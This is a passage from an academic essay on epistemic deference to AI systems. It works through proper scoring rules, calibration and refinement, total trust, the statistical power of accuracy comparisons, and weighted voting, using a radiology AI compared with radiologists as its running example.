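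Levinstein doubts that reflection on the idea of inaccuracy can by itself explain why scores should be proper. If scores were improper, a person with perfectly coherent credences might have to say, "My credence is 0.7, but I think 1 would be more accurate." That would be odd, but the oddness doesn't explain why some measures of distance are legitimate and others are not. Levinstein's own explanation is practical and depends on what people use credences for.

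### The logarithmic score

The best-known alternative to the Brier score is the logarithmic score, which is minus the natural logarithm of the credence a judge gave to the actual outcome. A credence of p scores −ln(p) if the statement is true and −ln(1 − p) if it is false, and lower is better. A credence of 0.8 scores 0.22 if the statement is true and 1.61 if it is false, while a credence of 0.5 always scores 0.69. The logarithmic score is also strictly proper. If someone with credence p reports q, their expected score changes with slope (q − p)/(q(1 − q)) as q increases, so it falls until q reaches p and rises afterwards.

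The two scores differ most on confident mistakes. The Brier score for a single statement is at most 1, but the logarithmic score has no upper limit. Under the logarithmic score, a credence of 0.99 in a false statement scores 4.6 and a credence of 0.999 scores 6.9. If a judge is certain of a single falsehood, their average logarithmic score is infinite, however well they do on everything else.

As a result, the two scores can rank the same judges differently. Suppose a system is right on 90% of yes-or-no questions and always has a credence of 0.99 in its answer, while an expert is right on 85% and always has a credence of 0.85. The system has a better Brier score than the expert (0.098 against 0.128) but a worse logarithmic score (0.470 against 0.423). Both scores are strictly proper, so propriety is no reason to prefer one ranking over the other.

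The logarithmic score is also very sensitive to small changes in credences near certainty. If the system's credences were 0.98 instead of 0.99, its logarithmic score would be 0.409 and it would beat the expert on both measures. If they were 0.999, its score would be 0.692, almost exactly what it would get by answering 0.5 to every question, although it would still be right 90% of the time. Its Brier score would barely change in either case. Anyone using the logarithmic score to compare an AI system with experts should therefore check whether the system's developers round or cap its credences, because that alone could determine which scores better.

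### Calibration, discrimination and difficulty

In the early 1970s the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed how to split the Brier score into three parts. Sort the statements into groups according to the credence that the judge gave them. Write nₖ for the number of statements in group k, pₖ for the credence, fₖ for the share of the group that is true, and f for the share of all N statements that is true. Then

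Brier score = (1/N) Σ nₖ(pₖ − fₖ)² − (1/N) Σ nₖ(fₖ − f)² + f(1 − f)

The first term measures calibration and is zero when calibration is perfect. The second measures discrimination and is larger when the judge's groups differ more in how often their statements are true. It has a minus sign because discrimination improves the score. The third measures the difficulty of the questions. It equals the score of someone who knows only what share of the statements is true and gives that share as the credence every time.

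In the example, suppose the system and the expert assess the same 1,000 statements, half of which are true. The system gives 500 of them a credence of 0.99, and 450 of those are true. It gives the other 500 a credence of 0.01, and 50 of those are true. The expert gives 500 a credence of 0.85, and 425 of those are true. The expert gives the other 500 a credence of 0.15, and 75 of those are true.

| | Calibration (lower is better) | Discrimination (higher is better) | Difficulty | Brier score |
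|---|---|---|---|---|
| System | 0.0081 | 0.1600 | 0.25 | 0.0981 |
| Expert | 0 | 0.1225 | 0.25 | 0.1275 |

The system discriminates better, but the expert is better calibrated. Difficulty is the same for both because they assessed the same statements. On a set where only 1% of the statements are true, difficulty would be 0.0099, which is why always answering 0.01 scores so well there. A system with a Brier score of 0.05 on one set of questions is therefore not necessarily superior to experts who scored 0.15 on another.

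Scores other than the Brier score also split in this way. In *On Comparing Probability Forecasters*, DeGroot and Fienberg (1983) prove that every strictly proper score for yes-or-no events is the sum of a calibration part and a part they call refinement, which combines discrimination and difficulty. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) extends the split to questions with more than two possible answers, such as which of several diseases a patient has.

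The split shows that the two scores rank the system and the expert in opposite orders because the logarithmic score penalizes overconfidence more heavily. On both scores, the system has better refinement, meaning that it is better at telling true statements from false ones. Its advantage is 0.0375 on the Brier score and 0.098 on the logarithmic score. Overconfidence worsens the system's Brier score by only 0.0081, which is too little to cancel that advantage, but it worsens the logarithmic score by 0.144, which is more than enough.

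### Raw credences and corrected ones

A user who knows the system's record can remove the penalty for overconfidence by reading each 0.99 as 0.90 and each 0.01 as 0.10. DeGroot and Fienberg show that this kind of correction works for any judge who isn't already well calibrated. Replacing each credence with the share of statements given that credence that are true improves every strictly proper score, because it removes the part of the score due to miscalibration and leaves the refinement part unchanged. In the example, the correction changes the ranking under the logarithmic score.

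| | System, raw (0.99) | System, corrected (0.90) | Expert (0.85) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 90% | 90% | 85% |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.098 | 0.090 | 0.128 |
| Logarithmic score (lower is better) | 0.470 | 0.325 | 0.423 |

There is a good argument for judging a system on its corrected credences. In *Calibeating*, Foster and Hart (2022) argue that refinement shows expertise and that calibration is a poor test of it, because forecasters can always make the calibration part of their score as small as they like. They also give a simple procedure by which anyone can improve any forecaster's calibration as the outcomes come in, without losing refinement. If calibration is so easy to add, it seems strange to call a system inferior for lacking it.

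But the credence condition applies to the system's own credences, which are the raw ones. I think this matters in practice, because many people who see "99%" on a screen will believe it.

If a hospital's doctors will see the system's raw credences, the hospital should judge the system on those. If software will correct the credences before doctors see them, the hospital should test the corrected versions and allow the experts the same correction, since they may be overconfident too.

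The correction doesn't need much data. With 100 checked answers, the estimate of a 90% hit rate has a standard error of three percentage points. A user who corrected to 0.87 instead of 0.90 would lose about 0.001 on the Brier score and 0.004 on the logarithmic score. The user has to estimate the correction on one set of questions and score it on another. If the same questions were used for both and the system never gave the same credence twice, replacing each credence with the share of true statements at that credence would turn all of them into 0 or 1 and make any record look perfect.

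A correction can also go out of date. If the system's hit rate fell to 70% on a new kind of scan, the corrected credences of 0.90 and 0.10 would have a Brier score of 0.25, no better than answering 0.5 every time.

### Winning on every proper score

We can avoid arguing about which score to use by asking when one source beats another on all of them. DeGroot and Fienberg answer this for well-calibrated forecasters. Forecaster A is at least as refined as forecaster B if someone could imitate B's forecasts by adding random noise to A's. The imitation must have the same statistical record as B's forecasts, but it need not match them on any particular day.

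The corrected system passes this test against the expert. If we choose one in sixteen of its forecasts at random and swap 0.90 with 0.10 in those, the favored answers are right 85% of the time (0.9 × 15/16 + 0.1 × 1/16 = 0.85). If we then relabel the credences as 0.85 and 0.15, the record is statistically equivalent to the expert's. Because this record is a degraded version of the system's, no proper score can put the expert ahead.

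A calibrated forecaster who gives a credence of p expects a Brier score of p(1 − p), which is highest at 0.5 and falls to zero at 0 and 1. Every strictly proper score for which lower is better has a curve that also bulges upward, though it need not be symmetrical. Spreading credences outward from their average while keeping them calibrated therefore improves the average score under any of these scores. The least refined calibrated forecaster gives the same credence every day, and the most refined gives only credences of 0 or 1 and is always right.

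Many pairs of forecasters can't be ranked like this, even when both are perfectly calibrated, because neither forecaster's record is a noisy version of the other's. Suppose half of all statements are true. A steady system gives every statement a credence of 0.8 or 0.2. A selective system is certain, and right, about 30% of the statements and gives the rest a credence of 0.5. The steady system has the better Brier score, 0.160 against 0.175, but the selective system has the better logarithmic score, 0.485 against 0.500.

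Which system is more useful depends on the decision. If a surgeon should operate only when the chance of cancer is at least 0.95, the steady system would never support operating, while the selective system would identify 15% of patients as certain to have cancer. For a cheap and harmless treatment that is worthwhile whenever the chance is above 0.5, the steady system is the better guide. It is wrong about 20% of patients, while the selective system is wrong about 35% because it has to guess on most of them.

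Schervish made the connection between scores and decisions exact in *A General Method for Comparing Probability Assessors* (1989). His method of comparing forecasters covers all proper scores and all simple choices between two options. Levinstein uses Schervish's theorem to interpret a proper score as the average loss over the decisions a person might face.

The Brier score shows how this works. Suppose someone should act if the chance that a statement is true is above a threshold t. In suitable units, acting when the statement is false costs t, and failing to act when it is true costs 1 − t. A person with credence x acts at every threshold below x. If the statement is false, the costs at those thresholds add up to

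∫₀ˣ t dt = x²/2

If it is true, the person has wrongly failed to act at every threshold above x, and the costs add up to

∫ₓ¹ (1 − t) dt = (1 − x)²/2

Doubling these gives the Brier score, which is therefore the right score for someone who expects all thresholds to be equally common. The logarithmic score comes from the same calculation with each threshold weighted by 1/(t(1 − t)). A threshold of 0.99 then counts about 25 times as much as one of 0.5, which is why the logarithmic score penalizes confident mistakes so heavily. It suits a person who often faces decisions that call for near certainty. This derivation is also Levinstein's practical case for propriety, since a rational person who values credences by the decisions they lead to will end up with a proper score.

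For comparing the raw system with the expert, the calculation is more useful than either score. The system is the better guide at thresholds between 0.1 and 0.9. The expert is better between 0.9 and 0.99, where the system's credences lead people to act when they shouldn't, and between 0.01 and 0.1, where they lead people not to act when they should. Below 0.01 and above 0.99, the two are equally good. After correction, the system is at least as good as the expert at every threshold and better between 0.1 and 0.9.

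Superiority in this strong sense is therefore only a partial ordering, since one source may be better than another, equal to it, or impossible to rank against it. DeGroot describes this as a drawback of a method whose rankings hold for every decision. Choosing a single strictly proper score restores a complete ranking, but for pairs like the steady and selective systems, which system wins depends on the score chosen. Stating the range of decisions for which a system is superior is more informative. The claim that a system is "better than radiologists for decisions with thresholds between 0.1 and 0.9" is weaker than the claim that it is "better than radiologists", but it is specific enough to act on.

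A source that scores worse than another on every measure may still be worth consulting. DeGroot constructs two well-calibrated experts who only give credences of 1/4 and 3/4. Anyone who hears one of them should adopt that expert's credence, but anyone who hears both can tell with certainty from the combination whether the event will happen. Real experts will rarely complement each other this well, but the example proves that comparing separate records can't show whether a hospital would lose information by ignoring its radiologists.

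All these comparisons describe past performance, and Schervish warns that a method suited to finding out who has forecast better may not be suited to predicting who will. A physician who has to rely on a person or system today needs an expectation about how accurate it will be, and philosophers have worked out what that expectation must be like before it makes sense to hand over the decision.

### Letting the better source decide

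Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021), in *Deference Done Better*, propose that you defer to a source when you would rather let it make any decision for you, on the basis of its credences and your preferences, than make the decision yourself. They prove that this is equivalent to a condition they call total trust. You totally trust a source if, for every quantity X and every number t,

your estimate of X, given that the source's estimate of X is at least t, is at least t

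A quantity here is anything with a numerical value, such as tomorrow's rainfall or the payoff of a bet. A statement counts as a quantity that is 1 if true and 0 if false, so an estimate of it is a credence.

A choice between two options that depends on a single statement shows how trust is linked to decisions. Suppose you should act if the chance of rain is at least t. Letting a forecaster decide is at least as good as never acting if rain has a chance of at least t on the occasions when she says t or more. It is at least as good as always acting if rain has a chance of at most t on the occasions when she says less than t. Trusting her about rain means that both conditions hold at every threshold.

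The same paper links trust to accuracy. You totally trust a source about a quantity if and only if you expect its estimate to be at least as accurate as yours on every strictly proper measure of accuracy, with a tie only if you are sure that its estimate equals yours. Together, the theorems say that expecting a source to be more accurate in this sense and preferring to let it decide are the same attitude. They hold under several conditions:

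- The number of possibilities is finite, and both you and the source have precise probabilities.
- You know your own credences, though you may not know the source's.
- For the equivalence with letting the source make any decision, you must expect it to be at least as accurate about every quantity. Expecting better credences in every statement is not enough.
- You must expect this on every strictly proper measure, which may be any that satisfies a mild continuity condition. A single measure such as the Brier score is not enough.

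The last condition matters because studies often report only one score. Dorst and colleagues give a counterexample that can be applied to a rain forecaster. Half the time she says 0.9, and you think it rains on 80% of those days. The other half she says 0.4, and you think it never rains on those days. Your own credence in rain is always 0.4. You expect her Brier score to be 0.165 and yours to be 0.24, so she seems better. Now suppose someone offers a bet that costs 85 cents and pays a dollar if it rains. She would buy it whenever she says 0.9, but you think it is worth only 80 cents on those days, so you would do better to refuse the bet than to let her decide. A better Brier score is therefore not a sufficient reason to hand over every decision, even if the score is certain to hold up.

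Total trust doesn't require a source to be perfectly calibrated. In an example from *local trust*, a LessWrong post explaining the theory, a forecaster named Alice only ever gives rain a credence of 0, 0.25, 0.75 or 1. When she says exactly 0.75, you move to 0.70, because you think she is slightly overconfident. When you learn only that she said at least 0.75, you move to 0.75, because she might be certain of rain, and you trust her completely when she is certain. You would let Alice decide any bet about rain for you, but you would do better still if you could hear her forecast, correct it and then decide yourself.

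Alice fails Elga's test for an expert, since you wouldn't simply adopt her credence of 0.75, and she also fails DeGroot's very similar test. Yet she is superior to you about rain in a clear sense. A source can therefore be better than you on every proper score even when you can use what you know of its record to improve on its credences.

The link between trust and expected accuracy holds for each quantity separately, so it applies to an AI system that is superior only on some questions, such as one that is good at reading scans and bad at everything else. Dorst and colleagues also show that if you would let a source make every decision that depends on a certain question, you must totally trust it about that question. They conjecture the converse but don't prove it in general.

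### Experts who doubt themselves

Dorst and colleagues developed total trust mainly to deal with experts who aren't sure they deserve deference. Elga's test belongs to a family of principles called Reflection, which tell you to adopt an expert's credences once you learn what they are. You can't follow these principles with an expert who isn't sure she is the expert. If you learn that the expert's credences are Dr. Adams's, you become certain that Dr. Adams is the expert. If she isn't certain of that herself, you can't adopt all of her credences.

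One of the paper's models can be illustrated with two radiologists who disagree about whether a new scanning protocol is reliable. Dr. Adams has a credence of 0.9 that it is, and Dr. Brown has a credence of 0.2. The better judge is whichever of them is closer to the truth, so it is Dr. Adams if the protocol is reliable and Dr. Brown if it isn't. Each has some doubt about being the better judge, and you don't know which of them it is. If you learned that the better judge's credence was 0.9, you would know that the judge was Dr. Adams and therefore that the protocol was reliable. Your credence would move to 1 rather than 0.9, so Reflection fails. But if your credence is 0.5 before you learn this, the better judge is closer to the truth than you are in either case. You would be glad to let that person decide, and total trust allows this.

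Under a weaker principle, New Reflection, you adopt the credences the expert would have after learning that she is the expert. This permits deference to Dr. Adams and Dr. Brown, but also to people who are reliably wrong. Suppose a purported expert has a credence of 0.2 that the protocol is reliable when it is, and 0.8 when it isn't. Either radiologist could work out the truth on learning who the expert is, so New Reflection permits deference in this case too. Yet anyone who let this purported expert choose a side in an even bet on the protocol's reliability would lose every time.

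Total trust rules this out. Dorst and colleagues prove that you can totally trust an uncertain expert exactly when two conditions hold. First, your own credences must be an average of those the expert might have. Second, each candidate's credences must be an average of what that candidate would think after learning that he or she is the expert and what the other candidates think. Dr. Adams's 0.9 meets the second condition because it lies between Dr. Brown's 0.2 and 1, the credence she would have if she learned she was the expert. Dr. Brown's 0.2 also meets it because it lies between 0 and Dr. Adams's 0.9. In the perverse case, the candidate who is the expert if the protocol is reliable has a credence of 0.2, but would need one between 0.8 and 1.

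An expert who doubts their own judgment can therefore still be superior, as long as their credences already account for that doubt correctly. The same applies to an AI system that assigns some probability to another source being the better judge. A physician should check whether the system's credences move toward the truth often enough to be worth following, and shouldn't hold its self-doubt against it.

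## How large the accuracy gap must be

The examples so far have treated every hit rate as known, but a hospital has results from only a limited number of scans, and a system that did better on those may have been lucky. Even a real advantage may be too small to justify changing how the hospital works. An advantage large enough to justify buying the system may still not be enough for a physician to decide whom to believe when the system and a radiologist disagree about a patient. Each of these judgments has its own threshold for the gap.

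### Telling a real gap from luck

Suppose a system is right on 90% of a set of yes-or-no questions and an expert is right on 85% of the same set. As in the example of the 1,000 scans, only the questions that exactly one of them got right are evidence about which is better, so McNemar's test, the usual test for paired results, counts only those. *The aggregation paradox for statistical rankings and nonparametric tests* explains that if the two are equally good, each of these questions is like the toss of a fair coin. If the system alone was right on 47 questions and the expert alone on 23, the chance that 70 fair tosses would split at least that unevenly is about 0.006, so luck is a poor explanation for the gap.

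A study can also miss a real gap. Its power is the chance that it will detect a gap of a given size, and researchers usually aim for 80%, while accepting a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is no gap. For comparisons between computer programs, *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) shows that power depends on the number of questions, the size of the gap and how often both sides get the same result. A standard approximation for the number of questions is

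n = (1.96 √D + 0.84 √(D − d²))² / d²

Here d is the gap in hit rates and D is the share of questions on which exactly one side is right. The 1.96 comes from the 5% false-alarm rate and the 0.84 from the 80% power. With d = 0.05 and D = 0.15, the numerator is (0.759 + 0.323)², or about 1.17, and dividing by 0.0025 gives about 470 questions. A gap of 0.03, which *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) uses in its worked example, would take about 1,300 questions at the same D.

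Researchers often have to guess D before they begin. D can't be smaller than the gap, and *Blinded sample size re-estimation in a comparative diagnostic accuracy study* sets its upper limit at the value expected if the two sides made their mistakes independently. For hit rates of 90% and 85%, D would then be between 0.05 and 0.22, and the study would need between about 155 and 690 questions. D could be as high as 0.25 if the two sides never missed the same question, which would raise the number to about 780. *Performance of Malnutrition Universal Screening Tool and Patient-Generated Subjective Global Assessment*, a Nairobi study of two ways to screen cancer patients for malnutrition, made this cautious assumption by adding the two tools' miss rates together.

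The choice of test also matters a little. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* compares several versions of the test and finds that the best-known exact version has considerably less power than the ordinary one, so a study that uses it needs more questions.

Many published comparisons are too small to detect the gaps they report. *PolyRoute* (2026) tests language software in twelve languages, with 322 questions in its main test set. On average, any two of its five best specially trained systems differed in correctness on only 3.6% of the questions, which makes small gaps easier to detect. But at a stricter false-alarm rate of 1%, the smallest detectable gap between them was still 3.6 points, and the largest actual gap was 2.8. Each language has only about 26 questions, so two systems that differ on a quarter of them would need a gap of 34 points for the difference to be detectable.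 For this reason, *PolyRoute* doesn't rank systems by language.

A result of "no significant difference" is therefore weak evidence that two sides are equally good. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (2026) compares ways of getting answers from language models on 150 questions each, with 95% intervals from ±2.6 to ±6.3 percentage points. As the paper says, such a result is consistent with any gap inside the interval. Conversely, when many systems are tested at once, some will look good by luck. A stricter false-alarm rate for each comparison guards against this but requires more questions, as *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out. With ten comparisons and a rate of 0.5% for each, the number needed rises from 470 to about 800.

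The credence condition needs its own test. Suppose the system that always has a credence of 0.99 is right on 90% of questions, the expert who always has 0.85 is right on 85%, and, as before, exactly one of them is right on 15%. The system's Brier score is better by 0.029, but detecting this takes about 920 questions, because the system's confident mistakes make the difference in scores vary so much from question to question. If software corrects the 0.99 to 0.90, the lead grows to 0.0375 and about 450 questions are enough. A study of 470 questions could therefore be large enough to establish that the uncorrected system meets the correctness condition but much too small to establish that it meets the credence condition. The demanding account requires both, and a study with 80% power for each might have as little as a 60% chance of detecting both.

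### Margins

A large enough study can detect a gap of any size, including one too small to matter. Clinical researchers therefore fix a margin in advance, usually the smallest difference that would matter to patients. To show that a new treatment is superior by a margin of two percentage points, the whole 95% confidence interval for the difference must lie above +2. To show that it is non-inferior, the whole interval must lie above −2, so that any loss is smaller than two points.

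Non-inferiority is a sensible aim when the new method has another advantage, such as lower cost or fewer side effects. For example, *Evaluation of different methods for the diagnosis of primary caries lesions*, a trial plan comparing a dental scanner with X-rays, sets a non-inferiority margin of 5%. An AI system that reads scans in seconds might be worth having even if it were no better than a radiologist. But showing only non-inferiority doesn't show that the system meets the correctness condition. Small losses can also add up. If one system is four points worse than the doctors, and each of the next two is four points worse than the system before it, each can pass a test against its predecessor with a five-point margin, though the third is twelve points worse than the doctors.

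The table gives four invented studies that compare a system with a radiologist, with margins of two points in both directions. In each study, either the system or the radiologist, but not both, was right on 15% of the scans.

| Scans | Gap in the system's favor | 95% interval | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 points | −2.5 to 12.5 | Inconclusive |
| 1,000 | 2 points | −0.4 to 4.4 | Non-inferior, superiority not shown |
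| 1,000 | 5 points | 2.6 to 7.4 | Superior by more than the margin |
| 20,000 | 1 point | 0.5 to 1.5 | Superior, but by less than the margin |

A study needs many more scans to show that the gap exceeds a set margin than to show that a gap exists. If the true gap is five points, 470 scans are enough to show that there is a gap, but about 1,290 are needed to show that it exceeds two points, and about 2,900 to show that it exceeds three.

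No formula gives the right margin, because it depends on how much harm the mistakes do. At a hospital network that reads 100,000 scans a year, one percentage point is 1,000 scans. A margin on the hit rate also treats all mistakes as equally bad. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 patients have cancer. The radiologist misses 10 of them and raises 140 false alarms, while the system misses 30 and raises 70. The system has the higher hit rate, 90% against 85%. But if a missed cancer is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the system's mistakes do as much harm as 370 false alarms, and the radiologist's do as much as 240. In a case like this, the hospital should set its margin in units of harm rather than percentage points of hit rate.

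### What a gap implies when the two sides disagree

Neither significance nor a margin tells a physician how likely the system is to be right when a radiologist disagrees with it. For yes-or-no questions, a short calculation does. Let a be the share of questions on which only the system is right, and b the share on which only the expert is right. The gap d is a − b. Two sides that give different answers to a yes-or-no question can't both be right or both be wrong, so D, the share on which they disagree, is a + b. Adding the two equations gives a = (D + d)/2, and the system is therefore right in

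a/D = 1/2 + d/(2D)

of the disagreements. If the system is right on 90% of questions and the expert on 80%, the answer depends on how their mistakes overlap.

| Overlap of mistakes | Share of questions on which they disagree | System right when they disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Expert is right only where the system is | 10% | 100% |
| Mistakes are independent | 26% | 69% |
| They never make a mistake on the same question | 30% | 67% |

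If a report gives only the two hit rates, a physician can therefore tell only that the system is right in somewhere between two thirds and all of the disagreements. Reporting D as well would give the exact share, and any study that tested the system and physicians on the same questions has the data to calculate D.

By Elga's definition, any gap in the system's favor makes it superior, so the size of the gap affects only how confident to be that the system is right when it and the experts disagree. But a study just large enough to detect a gap can estimate that confidence only roughly. In the study of 470 questions, with hit rates of 90% for the system and 85% for the experts, exactly one of the two is right on about 70 questions. The system is right on about 67% of these, with a 95% interval from 56% to 78%.

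The figure is also an average over different kinds of disagreement. Suppose that 1% of patients have cancer, that the system is right about 90% of patients with cancer and 90% of those without, that the radiologist is right about 80% of each group, and that their errors are independent within each group. The system is still right in 69% of all disagreements. When the system says "benign" and the radiologist says "cancer", the system is right 99.6% of the time. When the system says "cancer" and the radiologist says "benign", the system is right only 2.2% of the time, because cancer is rare and almost all of the system's positive verdicts are false alarms. A physician should therefore use the share for the kind of disagreement they face whenever there are enough past cases to estimate it.

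With more than two possible answers, both sides can give different wrong answers, as Janice and Danny sometimes did. If this happens on a share c of all questions, the system is right in 1/2 + (d − c)/(2D) of the disagreements, which is less than half whenever c is larger than d.

### One system against several experts

A physician who can ask several radiologists needs a way to weigh their answers against the system's. In 1982, Nitzan and Paroush found the best rule for yes-or-no questions. Each judge gets a weight equal to the logarithm of the odds that the judge is right,

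w = ln(p / (1 − p))

where p is the judge's hit rate, and the side with the larger total weight wins. *Consistency of weighted majority votes* (2013) notes that the rule is a simple consequence of the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a basic result about choosing between two hypotheses. A judge who is right half the time has a weight of zero. Under the rule's assumptions, a judge's weight depends only on that judge's own hit rate, as *Delegation and Participation in Decentralized Governance* (2025) points out.

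The rule is easy to apply because adding the logarithms of odds is the same as multiplying the odds. A system with a hit rate of 90% has odds of 9 to 1 of being right, and an expert with 80% has odds of 4 to 1. Against one dissenting expert, the odds favor the system by 9 to 4, which is equivalent to the 69% probability from the disagreement formula. Two experts who agree have combined odds of 16 to 1, and three have 64 to 1.

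| Dissenting experts, each right 80% of the time | Chance that a 90% system is right | Hit rate the system needs in order to prevail |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69% | above 80% |
| 2 | 36% | above 94.1% |
| 3 | 12% | above 98.5% |

So a 90% system should prevail over one such expert but not over two. Even when a system is superior to a panel as a whole, the panel's judgment should prevail in some cases. The 90% system is slightly more accurate than the majority of three such experts (89.6%), but a hospital that follows the system except when all three oppose it would be right 94.4% of the time.

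The rule depends on several assumptions:

- Both answers are equally likely before anyone has judged. If they aren't, the odds in favor of the likelier answer have to be multiplied in as well.
- Each judge is as good at recognizing "yes" cases as "no" cases.
- Everyone's hit rate is known. An expert who was right on 16 of 20 past questions might plausibly have a hit rate anywhere from 58% to 92%, and at the upper end would outweigh the system.
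- The judges make their mistakes independently of one another.

Independence is probably the least realistic of these assumptions. Suppose the second of two experts repeats the first one's answer on some share of the questions and judges independently on the rest. Once that share exceeds about 22%, the 90% system's answer should be preferred even when both experts disagree with it. For three experts who all give a common answer on some share of the questions, the threshold is about 31%. If experts always make the same mistakes, adding more of them doesn't help. *A Law of Large Numbers for Weighted Majority* gives an example in which all the voters receive the same signal, so an election is no more likely to pick the better candidate with a million voters than with one.

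A system may share some of the experts' mistakes. For example, developers often train medical systems on doctors' labels, so a system may have learned some of the doctors' errors. Agreement between a doctor and such a system is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent opinions. The doctor's dissent is also weaker evidence against the system's answer than the table suggests, because shared mistakes reduce the number of disagreements and leave the system right in a larger share of those that remain.

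### Preemption and weighing

Preemptionists think an authority's verdict should replace one's own reasons, so they would not have the physician multiply odds. Zagzebski (2014) models her view on Joseph Raz's theory of political authority in *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics*, which summarizes and defends her book on the subject. She argues that a source's belief has authority for me if I conscientiously judge that I am more likely to get the truth by believing what the source believes than by trying to work the matter out myself. On her view, I should then no longer weigh my other reasons.

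Any advantage seems to satisfy Zagzebski's condition. Yet Dougherty (2014), in *Zagzebski, Authority, and Faith*, quotes her as saying that a small difference is "not likely to be sufficient to ground authority". He finds this strange, because expertise comes in degrees and there is no clear point at which one's own reasoning should stop counting. Zagzebski could reply that people can rarely tell who is better when the difference is small, and the sample sizes above support this. But that obstacle is a lack of evidence, which a good study of a two-point gap would remove.

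The main argument for preemption is about track records. If the radiologist overrides the system in a random share s of their disagreements, her hit rate falls short of the system's by s × d, where d is the gap between the system's hit rate and her own unaided one. With a gap of ten points, overriding the system in a quarter of the disagreements lowers her hit rate by 2.5 points relative to the system's. She gains from overriding it only if she can pick out a group of disagreements in which she is right more than half the time. If she can't, the argument is correct about which answer to give.

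Weighing both judgments gives the same answers as deferring to the system. On a yes-or-no question with only two judges, the one with the larger weight always decides the result, so a radiologist who used the Nitzan–Paroush rule would side with the system every time. The two policies differ when she has to state a credence. Suppose both answers are equally likely beforehand, the system is right 90% of the time and the radiologist 80%, and their mistakes are independent.

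| Policy | Credence in the system's answer when she agrees | Credence when she disagrees | Hit rate | Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt the system's 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 90% | 0.090 |
| Weigh both opinions | 0.97 | 0.69 | 90% | 0.075 |

If she preempts her own judgment, she gets no fewer answers right, but her credences become less accurate because she ignores the information in her agreement or disagreement with the system. The track-record argument therefore supports preemption about answers much better than preemption about credences. How her agreement or disagreement should change her confidence depends on how her mistakes overlap with the system's. If she were right only when the system is right, her disagreement should raise her confidence in the system's answer to 100%, and her agreement should lower it to 89%.

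Dougherty also prefers weighing, but he averages credences. In his example, Maria has a credence of 0.8 and he has 0.9 on the same evidence. If her opinion should count twice as much as his, he ends up at 0.833; if only 10% more, at 0.848. Averaging is reasonable when people have judged the same evidence, but it goes wrong when each has separate evidence. If two independent judges favor an answer with odds of 4 to 1 and 9 to 1, their judgments together support a credence of 0.97, which is higher than either held alone.

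Dougherty allows two cases in which people should set their own reasoning aside completely. In the first, which is purely theoretical, they are certain that they have no idea what they are doing. In the second, which is common, someone else is so much better placed that their own investigation would almost certainly not change the result, so it isn't worth their time. Dougherty suspects that this practical point makes preemption attractive, and he may well be right. For example, a patient who doesn't read her own scan saves effort, but she has no reasons of her own to set aside.

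Others accept part of Zagzebski's view. Arnon Keren, in *Zagzebski on Authority and Preemption in the Domain of Belief* (2014), agrees that an authority's belief preempts other reasons but thinks she is wrong to justify this by analogy with political authority. Hexsel, in *Epistemic Authorities, Preemption and Predatory Behavior*, defends a narrower version on which a layperson can rationally disagree with an authority only in a limited range of cases. The dispute is then about which cases those are.

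### Lange's default deference

On Lange's account, users should defer by default to an AI system whose superiority is well established, unless one of four grounds for holding back applies. He thinks the usual objections to preemption are stronger for AI systems than for human authorities. Users may assume that a system with an excellent record has already considered whatever they know. AI systems also don't show hesitation or doubt as a struggling expert might. Many give no reasons, so a doctor who abandons her own reasoning has no other reasoning to put in its place.

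Lange describes the system's output as one reason among others, but under his rule the user defers whenever none of the four grounds applies. In those cases, the user's own reasons make no difference to the answer, as preemptionists want. So the difference between his view and preemption depends on how often the grounds apply, and the figures above help make those grounds more precise.

*Domain mismatch* occurs when the question lies outside the field in which researchers have validated the system. For example, an accuracy gap measured on adults' scans is little guide to whether the system or the expert is better at reading children's, so the calculation can't begin.

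Bias or recurring errors undermine the system's reliability. They matter most when the errors are concentrated in cases the user can recognize. If the system is right in 69% of its disagreements with a radiologist overall, but in only 40% of those about scans from one machine, the radiologist's judgment should prevail for that machine's scans.

A conflicting authority is a source that disagrees with the system and is comparably reliable. An expert who is right 80% of the time isn't comparable to a system that is right 90% of the time. But when two such experts agree, they are right 94% of the time if their mistakes are independent, so together they should count as a conflicting authority.

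*Novel evidence.* The user has reasons that the system plausibly didn't consider. Almost any radiologist knows something about a patient that isn't in the scan, so if any such fact were enough, radiologists could almost always override the system. When the odds start at 9 to 4 in the system's favor, the new evidence must favor the radiologist's answer by more than 2.25 to 1. If an old injury at exactly that spot is ten times as likely when the nodule is benign as when it is malignant, the odds move to 40 to 9 in favor of "benign", and she should override the system.

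A user's strong conviction that the system is wrong can sometimes count as evidence too. Elga describes two friends who divide a modest restaurant bill and get $28 and $280. The one who got $28 finds the other answer insane, and Elga thinks that person may rely on this reaction, because someone who finds a friend's answer insane is usually right. But if the friend finds $28 equally insane, and past disputes like this have gone each way about half the time, the two are equally likely to be right. A hospital's record of past overrides would show how far its radiologists can rely on such convictions.

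Lange thinks few current systems easily meet the requirements for deference, though some medical imaging systems come close. He adds that doctors who always defer may lose the skill to notice when a system fails. This is a reason for them to keep reading scans, but they could do so without overriding the system. A radiologist could record her own verdict before seeing the system's output, which would keep her in practice and produce the data needed to estimate D.

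### Why one threshold can't serve all stakes

How sure a person needs to be before acting depends on the stakes. Suppose the system diagnoses cancer, an independent radiologist who is right 80% of the time judges the case benign, and both answers were equally likely beforehand. The table shows how often the system has to be right for a physician to act on its diagnosis.

| Chance of cancer that the decision calls for | System hit rate needed |
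|---|---|
| 50% | 80% |
| 90% | 97.3% |
| 95% | 98.7% |
| 99% | 99.7% |

For a harmless treatment that is worthwhile whenever cancer is more likely than not, any accuracy advantage over the radiologist is enough to justify treating. For an operation that requires 95% certainty, the system must be almost 19 percentage points more accurate than a radiologist who is right 80% of the time, and the largest possible lead is 20 points. A physician with a credence of 0.69 in cancer can think that the system is probably right and still decline to operate, so a lead too small to justify the operation is not a reason to believe the radiologist instead.

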